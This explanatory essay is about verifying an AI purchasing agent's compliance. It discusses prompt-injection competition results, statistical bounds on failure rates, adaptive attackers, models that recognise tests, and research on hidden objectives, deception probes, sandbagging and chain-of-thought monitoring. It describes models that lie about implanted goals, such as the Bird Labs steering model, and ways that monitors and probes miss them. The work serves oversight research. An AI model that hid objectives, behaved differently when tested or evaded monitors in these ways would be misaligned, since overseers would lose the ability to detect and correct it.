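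Each scenario starts with a recorded conversation in which the agent is doing an ordinary task, such as looking for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one email, file or web page and tries to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the attack counts as a success only if ordinary code confirms that the agent took the harmful action and a language model then judges that the agent's final reply gives the user no sign of the attack.

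Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. The models all date from 2025 and have successors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran again several times up to August 2026, and its scenarios include unintended financial transactions, which are close to the purchasing agent's main risk.

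The rates depend on how the attacks were run and scored. Participants chose which models to attack and how hard to try, and they could see the agent's conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. In most scenarios, however, an agent counted as having resisted if it took the harmful action and then mentioned it in its reply. The purchasing company would want to count every order that went out, so its failure rate on the same attacks could be higher.

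The results also cast doubt on whether agents satisfy the clause on reporting errors. In thousands of successful attacks, the agent did something harmful and then gave the user an ordinary-looking summary. A completed task doesn't show that nothing went wrong, either. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of hidden instructions, GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, but often carried out the planted instructions too.

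The company has to test the whole agent at work, because asking the model whether a suspicious catalogue page contains an attack doesn't reliably show whether the agent would follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models both ways on the same web pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction while working, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked. Koch and Wellbrock cite similar evidence that a model's refusals in text don't reliably carry over to its tool calls.

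### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the company sends the agent *n* requests with hidden instructions and it resists them all. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

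The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

So 300 clean trials support the claim "below 1%", but "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000 clean trials. Few published tests are that large. The largest one reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) had 2,100 prompts, enough to support "below 0.14%". A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 tries would have a 73% chance of producing none on a well-known set of 313 prompts.

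Any failure raises the bound. The agent that asked for approval in 398 of 400 large requests failed in 0.5% of them, but the result only supports a claim of "below about 1.6%". With one failure, the company would need 473 trials instead of 300 to claim "below 1%". It also can't correct the prompt, rerun the failed case and report the whole set as free of failures, because the corrected agent is a different agent and the engineers chose the correction to pass that case.

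Some safety targets are too strict for behavioural testing to verify. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Verifying that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight, so aviation engineers also have to model how each part can fail.

A published failure rate of "0%" may not support any bound on the true failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers and found that some didn't include the number of trials or a rounding rule. Without these, a reader can't tell whether "0%" means 0 failures in 20 trials or 2 in 500, which is 0.4% before rounding.

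### A hundred tasks in a row

A low failure rate per task can still mean frequent trouble. If the agent handles each order correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 orders in a row right is:

*0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

An agent would need to get about 99.9% of orders right to have a 90% chance of completing 100 without an error. Supporting that figure takes roughly 3,000 trials without an error.

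Real errors tend to cluster, which changes the result. An agent that fails only on foreign-currency orders could easily handle 100 domestic orders without a mistake and then get a whole batch of foreign ones wrong. The 37% is best treated as an illustration of how quickly small error rates add up.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. At least one model had failed an early version of each question, so the set is harder for models than everyday questions would be. It also tests single answers rather than work with tools, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. A purchasing agent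 that works mainly with text might be more consistent, but its tasks have many more steps where it could make a mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of repeated runs of a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models, consistency and the other measures of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues leave violations of safety rules out of their overall score because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

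### What breaks the calculation

The bound depends on four assumptions, and each can fail in an ordinary test.

| Assumption | What can break it in the purchasing agent's tests |
|---|---|
| The trials are independent | Running the same request many times |
| The test cases are like real use | Requests that the testers invented, or a change in what employees ask for |
| The scorer is correct | A check that misses some bad orders |
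| The agent is unchanged | A new model, prompt or tool |

Repeated runs are useful because a single run can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a small model gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. But repeats add less information than new cases. Suppose the company tests 30 requests ten times each and sees no failures. If the agent always treats the same request in the same way, the company has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of the 1% it would be with 300. The correct bound is usually between the two. Biyani and colleagues account for this by grouping results by task when they calculate their margins of error.

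Failures with a shared cause also undermine a common argument for adding a second agent. If two agents each miss 1% of bad orders, only 1 in 10,000 would get past both, provided the agents fail independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so we can't simply multiply their failure rates.

A change in the mix of requests can alter the failure rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary requests and 10% of urgent ones. If 2% of the test requests are urgent, its overall failure rate is about 0.7%. If 20% of December's requests are urgent, the rate rises to 2.4%. Pan and colleagues want the company to state in advance which users, inputs and conditions a reliability claim covers. A new model also needs new tests, so 30,000 runs without a failure could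 stop being valid evidence on the day the vendor retires the old model.

### When the scorer is wrong

Failures that the scorer misses raise the upper bound that a test can support on the failure rate. If the scorer detects a share *s* of real failures, then *n* trials with no recorded failures support a bound of about 3/(*n* × *s*). With 300 such trials and a scorer that misses half the failures, the company can claim only that the failure rate is below 2%.

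Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faulty scoring is common even in well-known tests. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers two main questions: whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and whether a positive score means that it completed the task. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had flaws on the first question and seven on the second.

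The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should leave the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing passed these tasks and scored 38%, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

These four clauses are especially open to this mistake, because an agent that does nothing never sends an unapproved order or follows a hidden instruction. The company should therefore include plenty of requests that the agent ought to complete, and score a do-nothing agent on the whole test. The checklist also warns about scorers that search for words. A program that looks for "approved" in the agent's reply would accept "the buyer has not approved this". Checking what reached the dummy order service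 is safer.

Some conduct is hard to score with ordinary code, so testers use a language model as the judge. The choice of scorer can noticeably change the result. In *INFUSE*, a model judged 19.6% of attacks successful, while fixed rules applied to the same runs gave 15.4%. The checklist includes evidence of how often such a judge agrees with people. For the purchasing agent, two buyers could grade 100 runs without seeing the judge's scores, and the company could estimate *s* from the failures they find.

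*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a test that applies the checklist. The agent never sees the final test data, a separate agent calculates the scores, and another checks each run for signs of cheating. The purchasing company could likewise hide some test requests from the engineers who adjust the prompt, since a prompt tuned on the test cases will do better on those than on new ones.

### Attackers who adapt

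A failure rate is an average over the test cases. Let *q(x)* be the share of cases with the text *x*, and *f(x)* the chance that the agent fails on it:

*average failure rate = Σ q(x) × f(x)*

An attacker chooses texts deliberately, so the relevant figure for an attack is *f(x)* for the worst text the attacker can find. Suppose one product description in 10,000 would make the agent choose the wrong vendor. A test with 300 random descriptions has a 97% chance of including no such description, but a supplier who finds one can use it in every catalogue.

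Chen and colleagues compared fixed and revisable attacks on seven web-browsing agents. Hidden instructions copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text after each failure, the success rate rose to about 31% for the most resistant agent and above 90% for four of the others. Attacks that had to make the agent change something, such as by sending an order, were harder than attacks that only had to alter an answer, but they still succeeded on more than half of tasks for five of the seven agents.

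The competition results support the same conclusion. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but at that rate an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the participants apparently hadn't run out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and then use it on another.

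More random trials don't solve this problem. As with sandbox escape tests, the company can hire people to attack the agent and report how many attempts they made, what they could see and how long they had. The result is evidence about attackers with similar skill and resources. The gate is a better safeguard against the most serious outcomes. Hidden text might lead the model to choose a worse vendor from the approved list, but the gate still blocks unlisted vendors and holds large orders for a buyer.

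### Models that recognise a test

Even a large test with a good scorer may not reflect normal use if the model can tell that it is a test. Biyani and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 indicating that models can recognise tests and may act differently when they do. (Models can also mistake real systems for part of a test, as some did with real companies' systems in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.) If the purchasing agent takes more care when it recognises a test, 30,000 clean trials give a precise bound on how it behaves in tests but little information about next month's orders. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrow claims, such as robustness to specified conditions, but not for claims that a model has no hidden objective.

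One response is to make tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues had two language models estimate how likely each session was to be a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sessions from the two coding benchmarks averaged 0.92 and 0.97 even without the stop request. The real developers' sessions averaged 0.43 without the request and 0.79 with it. Transcripts of ordinary use averaged 0.81, so the models rated the tests built from real sessions as no more likely to be tests than real work.

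These are the opinions of outside judges, and the model under test may detect different things. The less recognisable tests also didn't produce clearly worse behaviour. Models failed to stop in 1.4% of tests on the real sessions and in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on the two benchmarks, but the set-ups differ, so the three figures are hard to compare.

The purchasing company could build its tests from last quarter's requests and catalogues, after removing personal data. It should avoid clues that the agent is being tested, such as a vendor called "Test Supplier" or forty requests in a row for 5,001 euros. It could also run the same cases in an obviously artificial version. If the agent behaves much better in that version, a likely reason is that it recognised the test.

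The company can also grade a random sample of finished runs from real use, using either people or a scorer it has checked. The agent then has no test to recognise, and the cases are real requests. If a sample of 300 runs contains no failures, the same arithmetic supports a failure rate below 1% for the period sampled, provided the log is complete.

Random sampling works better for everyday conduct, such as whether the agent asks about an unclear quantity, than for rare events. If employees send the agent a stop message twice a month, the company would need more than twelve years to collect 300 cases, and it would learn about each failure only after the harm was done. The company can instead take the beginning of a real session, add a stop message and replay it with the dummy order service, much as Biyani and colleagues did.

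## Which obligations resist machine verification, and could better methods change that?

More test runs give a more precise estimate of how the purchasing agent behaves, but some clauses could not be settled by any number of runs. Suppose the company's policy also requires that people can oversee the agent effectively, that an independent person audits it every year, and that the model has no concealed objective. All three requirements are judgement-dependent, but for different reasons, so a method that helps with one may not help with the others.

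### Open wording, facts about people and hidden properties

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why general wording like this can't settle every case in advance. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of language open texture, and gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove it. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want to happen in the cases they didn't foresee. Better software can't look up a decision that lawmakers haven't made.

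A tool can check whether logs are kept for the six-month minimum in Article 19, but not whether the period is "appropriate" to the system's purpose. If a rejected job applicant complains after eight months, a regulator or court may have to decide whether keeping logs for only six was appropriate. Seth and Sankarapu point to a similar gap in Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" the system's output. The Act sets no threshold for correctness and names no method of checking it. A provider could offer a heat map of the words that most influenced an answer, which would fit the Act's wording but might explain very little.

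People can narrow open texture by deciding what the vague terms require. Buscemi and colleagues say that many of the Act's provisions need interpreting case by case, in light of the system's use, surroundings and changing risks. They also mention the European standards then in preparation, and companies that follow these would be presumed to comply with the Act. If a standards committee defined effective oversight as, say, a stop button that works within two seconds, a tool could test the button against that definition.

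The auditor's independence is a different problem, because its meaning is fairly clear. An independent auditor would report a serious fault even if it meant losing next year's contract. A tool can check that the auditor owns no shares in the company and didn't help build the agent, but neither fact shows what the auditor would do under pressure. Tools also have only indirect signs of a reviewer's competence.

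Authority depends on institutions as much as on individuals. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal disagreed. Even a perfect log of the conversation could not have settled who was responsible, because that was a question of law.

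A concealed objective, by contrast, would be a fact about the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to have one so they could try to detect it. When a business customer asks about renting graphics processors, the model steers them towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies doing so if asked. It behaves normally with customers on the free plan. A purchasing agent built on a model like this could favour one approved vendor for years, at prices that never look unreasonable. Better methods could probably help most here, because there is something definite to find.

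### Two models with the same test record

Seth and Sankarapu's paper, from May 2026, argues that behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no concealed objective. The argument has five steps:

1. Laws and standards increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objective.
2. A behavioural test records only what the model outputs during the test.
3. A model with a hidden objective might suppress it whenever it is under test.
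4. Its record would then be identical to that of a model without the objective.
5. Anyone who judges by the record alone must give both models the same verdict, so a pass doesn't verify that the objective is absent.

The claim about the law is the easiest to dispute. It rests on an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of them against the original texts. They also concede that many of these instruments are deliberately written to call for a documented process instead of proof of an outcome. The purchasing company would face the problem only because it wrote the requirement into its own policy.

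The rest of the argument is sound, and works in the same way as the proof that a log can't show its own completeness. Its crux is how well a model can hide. Identical records rule out certainty, but a clean test can still be evidence if most models with hidden objectives would slip up. Let *h* be the probability of a hidden objective before testing, and *d* the chance that the tests would expose one. If models without such an objective always pass, then:

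*P(hidden objective, given a pass) = h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)*

With *h* at 10% and *d* at 80%, a pass lowers the probability to about 2%. If the model hides perfectly, *d* is zero and the probability stays at 10%. Nobody knows *d* for a new model. Researchers can estimate it only from models whose objectives they already know, and *d* could fall as models get better at recognising tests.

Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims of this kind, and for narrower ones they accept safety arguments built on behavioural evidence as legitimate. Their table of claim types makes the division:

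| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified conditions | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Most of the purchasing agent's test-dependent clauses belong in the top half, but the division is a little too neat. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that works on a model's internals and often found substantial bias where an ordinary input-output test had found little. A different input-output test then confirmed the bias, so behavioural evidence was sufficient, but only once someone had chosen the right test.

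The row on capabilities also covers only their presence. To show that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability, a tester has to rule out that it is deliberately underperforming, which poses the same difficulty as ruling out a hidden objective.

### Looking inside the model

If two models leave the same record, a larger record might distinguish them. It could include activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes while it works. Two models could give the same answer, word for word, and still produce different activations. Researchers train small classifiers called probes on these numbers, for instance to tell honest answers from lies.

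Seth and Sankarapu cite promising figures from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which introduced one such probe. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, was between 0.96 and 0.999; guessing would score 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still thought the performance too weak for a robust defence.

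Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the published detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the code. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of whole answers, but the code calculated it from individual tokens. With that corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

Most earlier tests had used models that lie because a prompt tells them to or gives them a reason. Cooney and colleagues then tried a harder case, training 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. On these models, the same probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors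 might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Probes can also learn to detect the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models simple sums and told them to answer in square brackets. They then compared the correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned to detect obedience rather than truthfulness. A probe trained to avoid this confusion did much better, but von Klinski and colleagues expect other such confusions to remain.

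The newest results are more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 examples and tested them on the case that worries Seth and Sankarapu, in which two models deny having the same hidden goal but only one has it. The test leaves out the models' written reasoning, so the text does not show which one is lying. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was above 0.9 for five, just over 0.8 for two and 0.63 for one.

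The Bird Labs model shows where such an audit could fail. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials on the business plan, but flagged only 2% of its denials on the free plan, where the model behaves normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who questioned the model through a free account would probably have cleared it.

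This research also involves a circularity, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To test a lie detector, researchers need known lies, so they have to establish what the model believes by some other method. Both teams relied partly on the model's written reasoning for this. Their tests therefore contain only lies that another method could already detect, and a model that hides its objective more thoroughly might also be harder for the probes to catch.

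Prompting a model can reveal hidden behaviour better than examining its internals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading activations, by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

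This result weakens the claim that only internal evidence can expose a hidden objective. But the tools were looking for something researchers had implanted, and the best one still failed in 42% of runs. If a company used it and found nothing, that would be some evidence that the model had no hidden objective, but not proof. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that it is unclear whether success with implanted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

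### Who can get access

The purchasing company couldn't run most of these checks anyway, because probes need the model's activations and the vendor keeps the model on its own servers. Seth and Sankarapu argue that independent auditors are mostly in the same position, because voluntary agreements with AI developers usually let them test only a model's behaviour.

In one proposed trial, a developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help with bioweapons, and supports it with three kinds of evidence from the model's internals. First, a probe must recognise the relevant requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Second, disabling particular components must reduce refusals, which suggests that those components cause them. Third, a comparison with the model before safety training must show that the mechanism developed during that training. An independent verifier repeats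 all three tests inside secure hardware, which keeps the model secret, and publishes the result even if the check fails.

The trial is currently feasible only for fairly small models. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware could handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of checks on the largest models. They also take seriously the objection that internal evidence might replace one kind of weak assurance with another, since a developer could train a model specifically to pass the probes. If the trial fails, they would have governments ask for narrower claims. Testing before narrowing the claims seems right, because the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie reached an AUROC of only 0.75, well below the proposed minimum.

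Customers with less access could use another measure from Hollinsworth and colleagues: how likely a model is to answer "no" instead of "yes" when asked whether it told the truth. This score separated true from false denials about as well as their probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. It needs only the probabilities of the model's next words, which some vendors' interfaces return. Like any other test, it can miss a problem if the company asks in a setting where the model behaves normally.

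### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and anyone who can see this text can look for signs of a hidden objective. When Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to lie, a language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than any probe. This was partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

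The method depends on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that they are doing so less reliably. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to better initial training, which improves a model's unwritten reasoning, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they grow more capable.

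Reading the agent's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts. According to AISI's summary, it concluded that current techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that may not last. Suspicious reasoning would give the purchasing company a good reason to investigate the agent, but innocent reasoning would be weak evidence that the agent isn't hiding anything.

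### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious reply is to prove that the system is safe whatever the model wants. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building AI systems from the start so that such proofs are possible. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee might take this form, where *W* is the world model, *S* the set of acceptable outcomes and ε a small number:

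*according to W, the probability of an outcome outside S is at most ε*

The purchasing agent's approval gate is a very small example. Its world model contains little more than an order's total and whether a buyer approved it, and its specification is one line long. The proof covers anything the model might send, so it holds even if the model has a concealed objective. It avoids Seth and Sankarapu's argument because it establishes a different claim. They make a similar point about methods for controlling untrusted models, which limit the harm a model can do as long as the controls hold but don't show what the model itself is like.

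Extending this beyond the gate is difficult. A proof that the agent never harms the company's business would need a world model that predicts how suppliers respond to an aggressive offer, which of them might go bankrupt and how staff would react to cheaper chairs. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this is a general problem with the approach, because a proof is about symbols, and a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. Some of the worst threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems that nobody can model or measure in enough detail.

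Dalrymple and colleagues accept that world models and specifications are major technical challenges. They suggest world models that include their own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is a probability instead of a certainty. This helps with known uncertainty, such as next month's price of steel, but less with something the model leaves out, because the calculated probability is then wrong too. Both sides could be right about different systems, since the proposal looks realistic for equipment that engineers already describe with equations and much less realistic for an agent that negotiates with people.

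### Cheaper proofs and the specification problem

Until recently, the effort that proofs required was a strong objection in itself. The original proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. In mathematics, a team led by Georges Gonthier took six years to produce a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, finishing in 2012. The theorem is only one step towards the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups and has a human proof of about 15,000 pages. AI has quickly reduced the effort required, and in 2026 it helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the whole classification.

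Proving properties of software is different work, but it should benefit too. The purchasing company might soon be able to prove properties of its order service and currency conversion that it can now only test. As with Tether's proofs, the company wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proofs. More clauses would then be artifact-checkable with the certainty of a proof.

Verification also requires agreement on what to prove. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what the classification theorem states and on the definitions it uses, but there is no such agreement on what "the agent acts in the company's interest" means. Li and colleagues note that formal verification takes its specification as given. They argue that people have to answer the separate questions of whether the specification matches the goal that somebody authorised and who may change that goal.

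AI that writes proofs quickly can even make a careless specification more dangerous. Suppose the company asks for a proof that the agent always picks the cheapest offer, and the specification treats a missing delivery charge as zero. The AI could prove this within minutes, the checker would accept the proof, and the company would pay too much whenever a supplier left the charge out. In the past, an engineer who spent weeks on the proof might have noticed the mistake in the specification.

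AI could also help with specifications by drafting one from the company's policy and looking for surprising cases that the draft allows, such as an offer with no delivery charge. A buyer would still have to judge whether each case is acceptable, but that judgement would be easier. The world model has a further problem, because only observation can show whether suppliers behave as it predicts, and their behaviour may change.

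Proofs that take less work would help least with the clause on concealed objectives. To prove that a model has no concealed objectives, someone would first have to define an objective in terms of the billions of numbers that make up the model, and there is no accepted definition.

### When a measurable substitute misleads

An operator who can't directly verify compliance with a clause can measure something that usually accompanies compliance. To check for a concealed preference between vendors, the company could take 300 past requests, swap the vendors' names in the catalogues and run each request with the original and swapped names. If the agent judges offers by price and quality, it should choose the same offer whichever vendor's name is on it. This ordinary behavioural test compares pairs of runs, so a monitor of single runs couldn't do it.

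The substitute misleads if it can give a good result when the property it represents is absent. With the Bird Labs model, this would happen if the company ran the test from a free account. It could also happen if the preference depended on something other than the name, such as a phrase in the vendor's product descriptions that the swap left in place. The probes that detected obedience instead of truth failed for the same reason. Obedience and truth coincided in the training examples, and nobody noticed until von Klinski and colleagues separated them. Before relying on a substitute, the company should try to construct cases in which its result doesn't match the property.

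Pressure to pass makes this worse, because if the vendor knew that customers run the name-swapping test, it could train the model to pass without removing the preference. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

Much of the harm comes from how people report the result. "The agent's choice followed the offer in 300 name-swapped requests" is accurate and another tester could check it, but "The agent has no hidden preferences" goes well beyond the evidence. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but readers tend to give it more weight than it deserves.

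### Safety cases

A safety case can set out such steps openly. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. The company could write one to argue that no concealed preference in the model will cost the company much money.

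| Step in the argument | Evidence | What the company still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can buy only from approved vendors | Proof of the gate, and the policy on its keys | The approved vendors deserve their place |
| Vendors' names don't affect its choices | The name-swapping test | The model behaves the same outside the test |
| Buyers would refuse badly overpriced large orders | Planted orders with inflated prices | Buyers are as careful with real orders |
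| Any remaining preference costs little | Past orders compared with rival offers | The catalogues include the best rival offers |

A tool can check much of the middle column, including whether somebody has repeated each test since the last model update. It can't tell whether the four steps together justify the claim, or whether the assumptions are reasonable. The clause is still judgement-dependent, but the argument gives the person judging it specific assumptions to challenge. The argument is possible because the claim is more modest than "the model has no concealed objective".

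Cooney and colleagues sketched a safety case for the harder claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control by copying itself elsewhere. The argument starts from the rate at which a lie detector misses lies. It also requires assuming that the researchers' test models really were lying, that the models didn't make their lies easier to catch during the test, and that the test was at least as demanding as the pressures of real training. Cooney and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make this argument with high confidence.

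Seth and Sankarapu doubt that success in other industries carries over to claims like this one. Engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and physics and chemistry limit what can happen, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier model might fail.

Even in aviation, a safety case can mislead when people write it to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. A script could have counted the unfinished entries, but recognising the design flaw that probably caused the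 fire would have taken an engineer willing to look for it.
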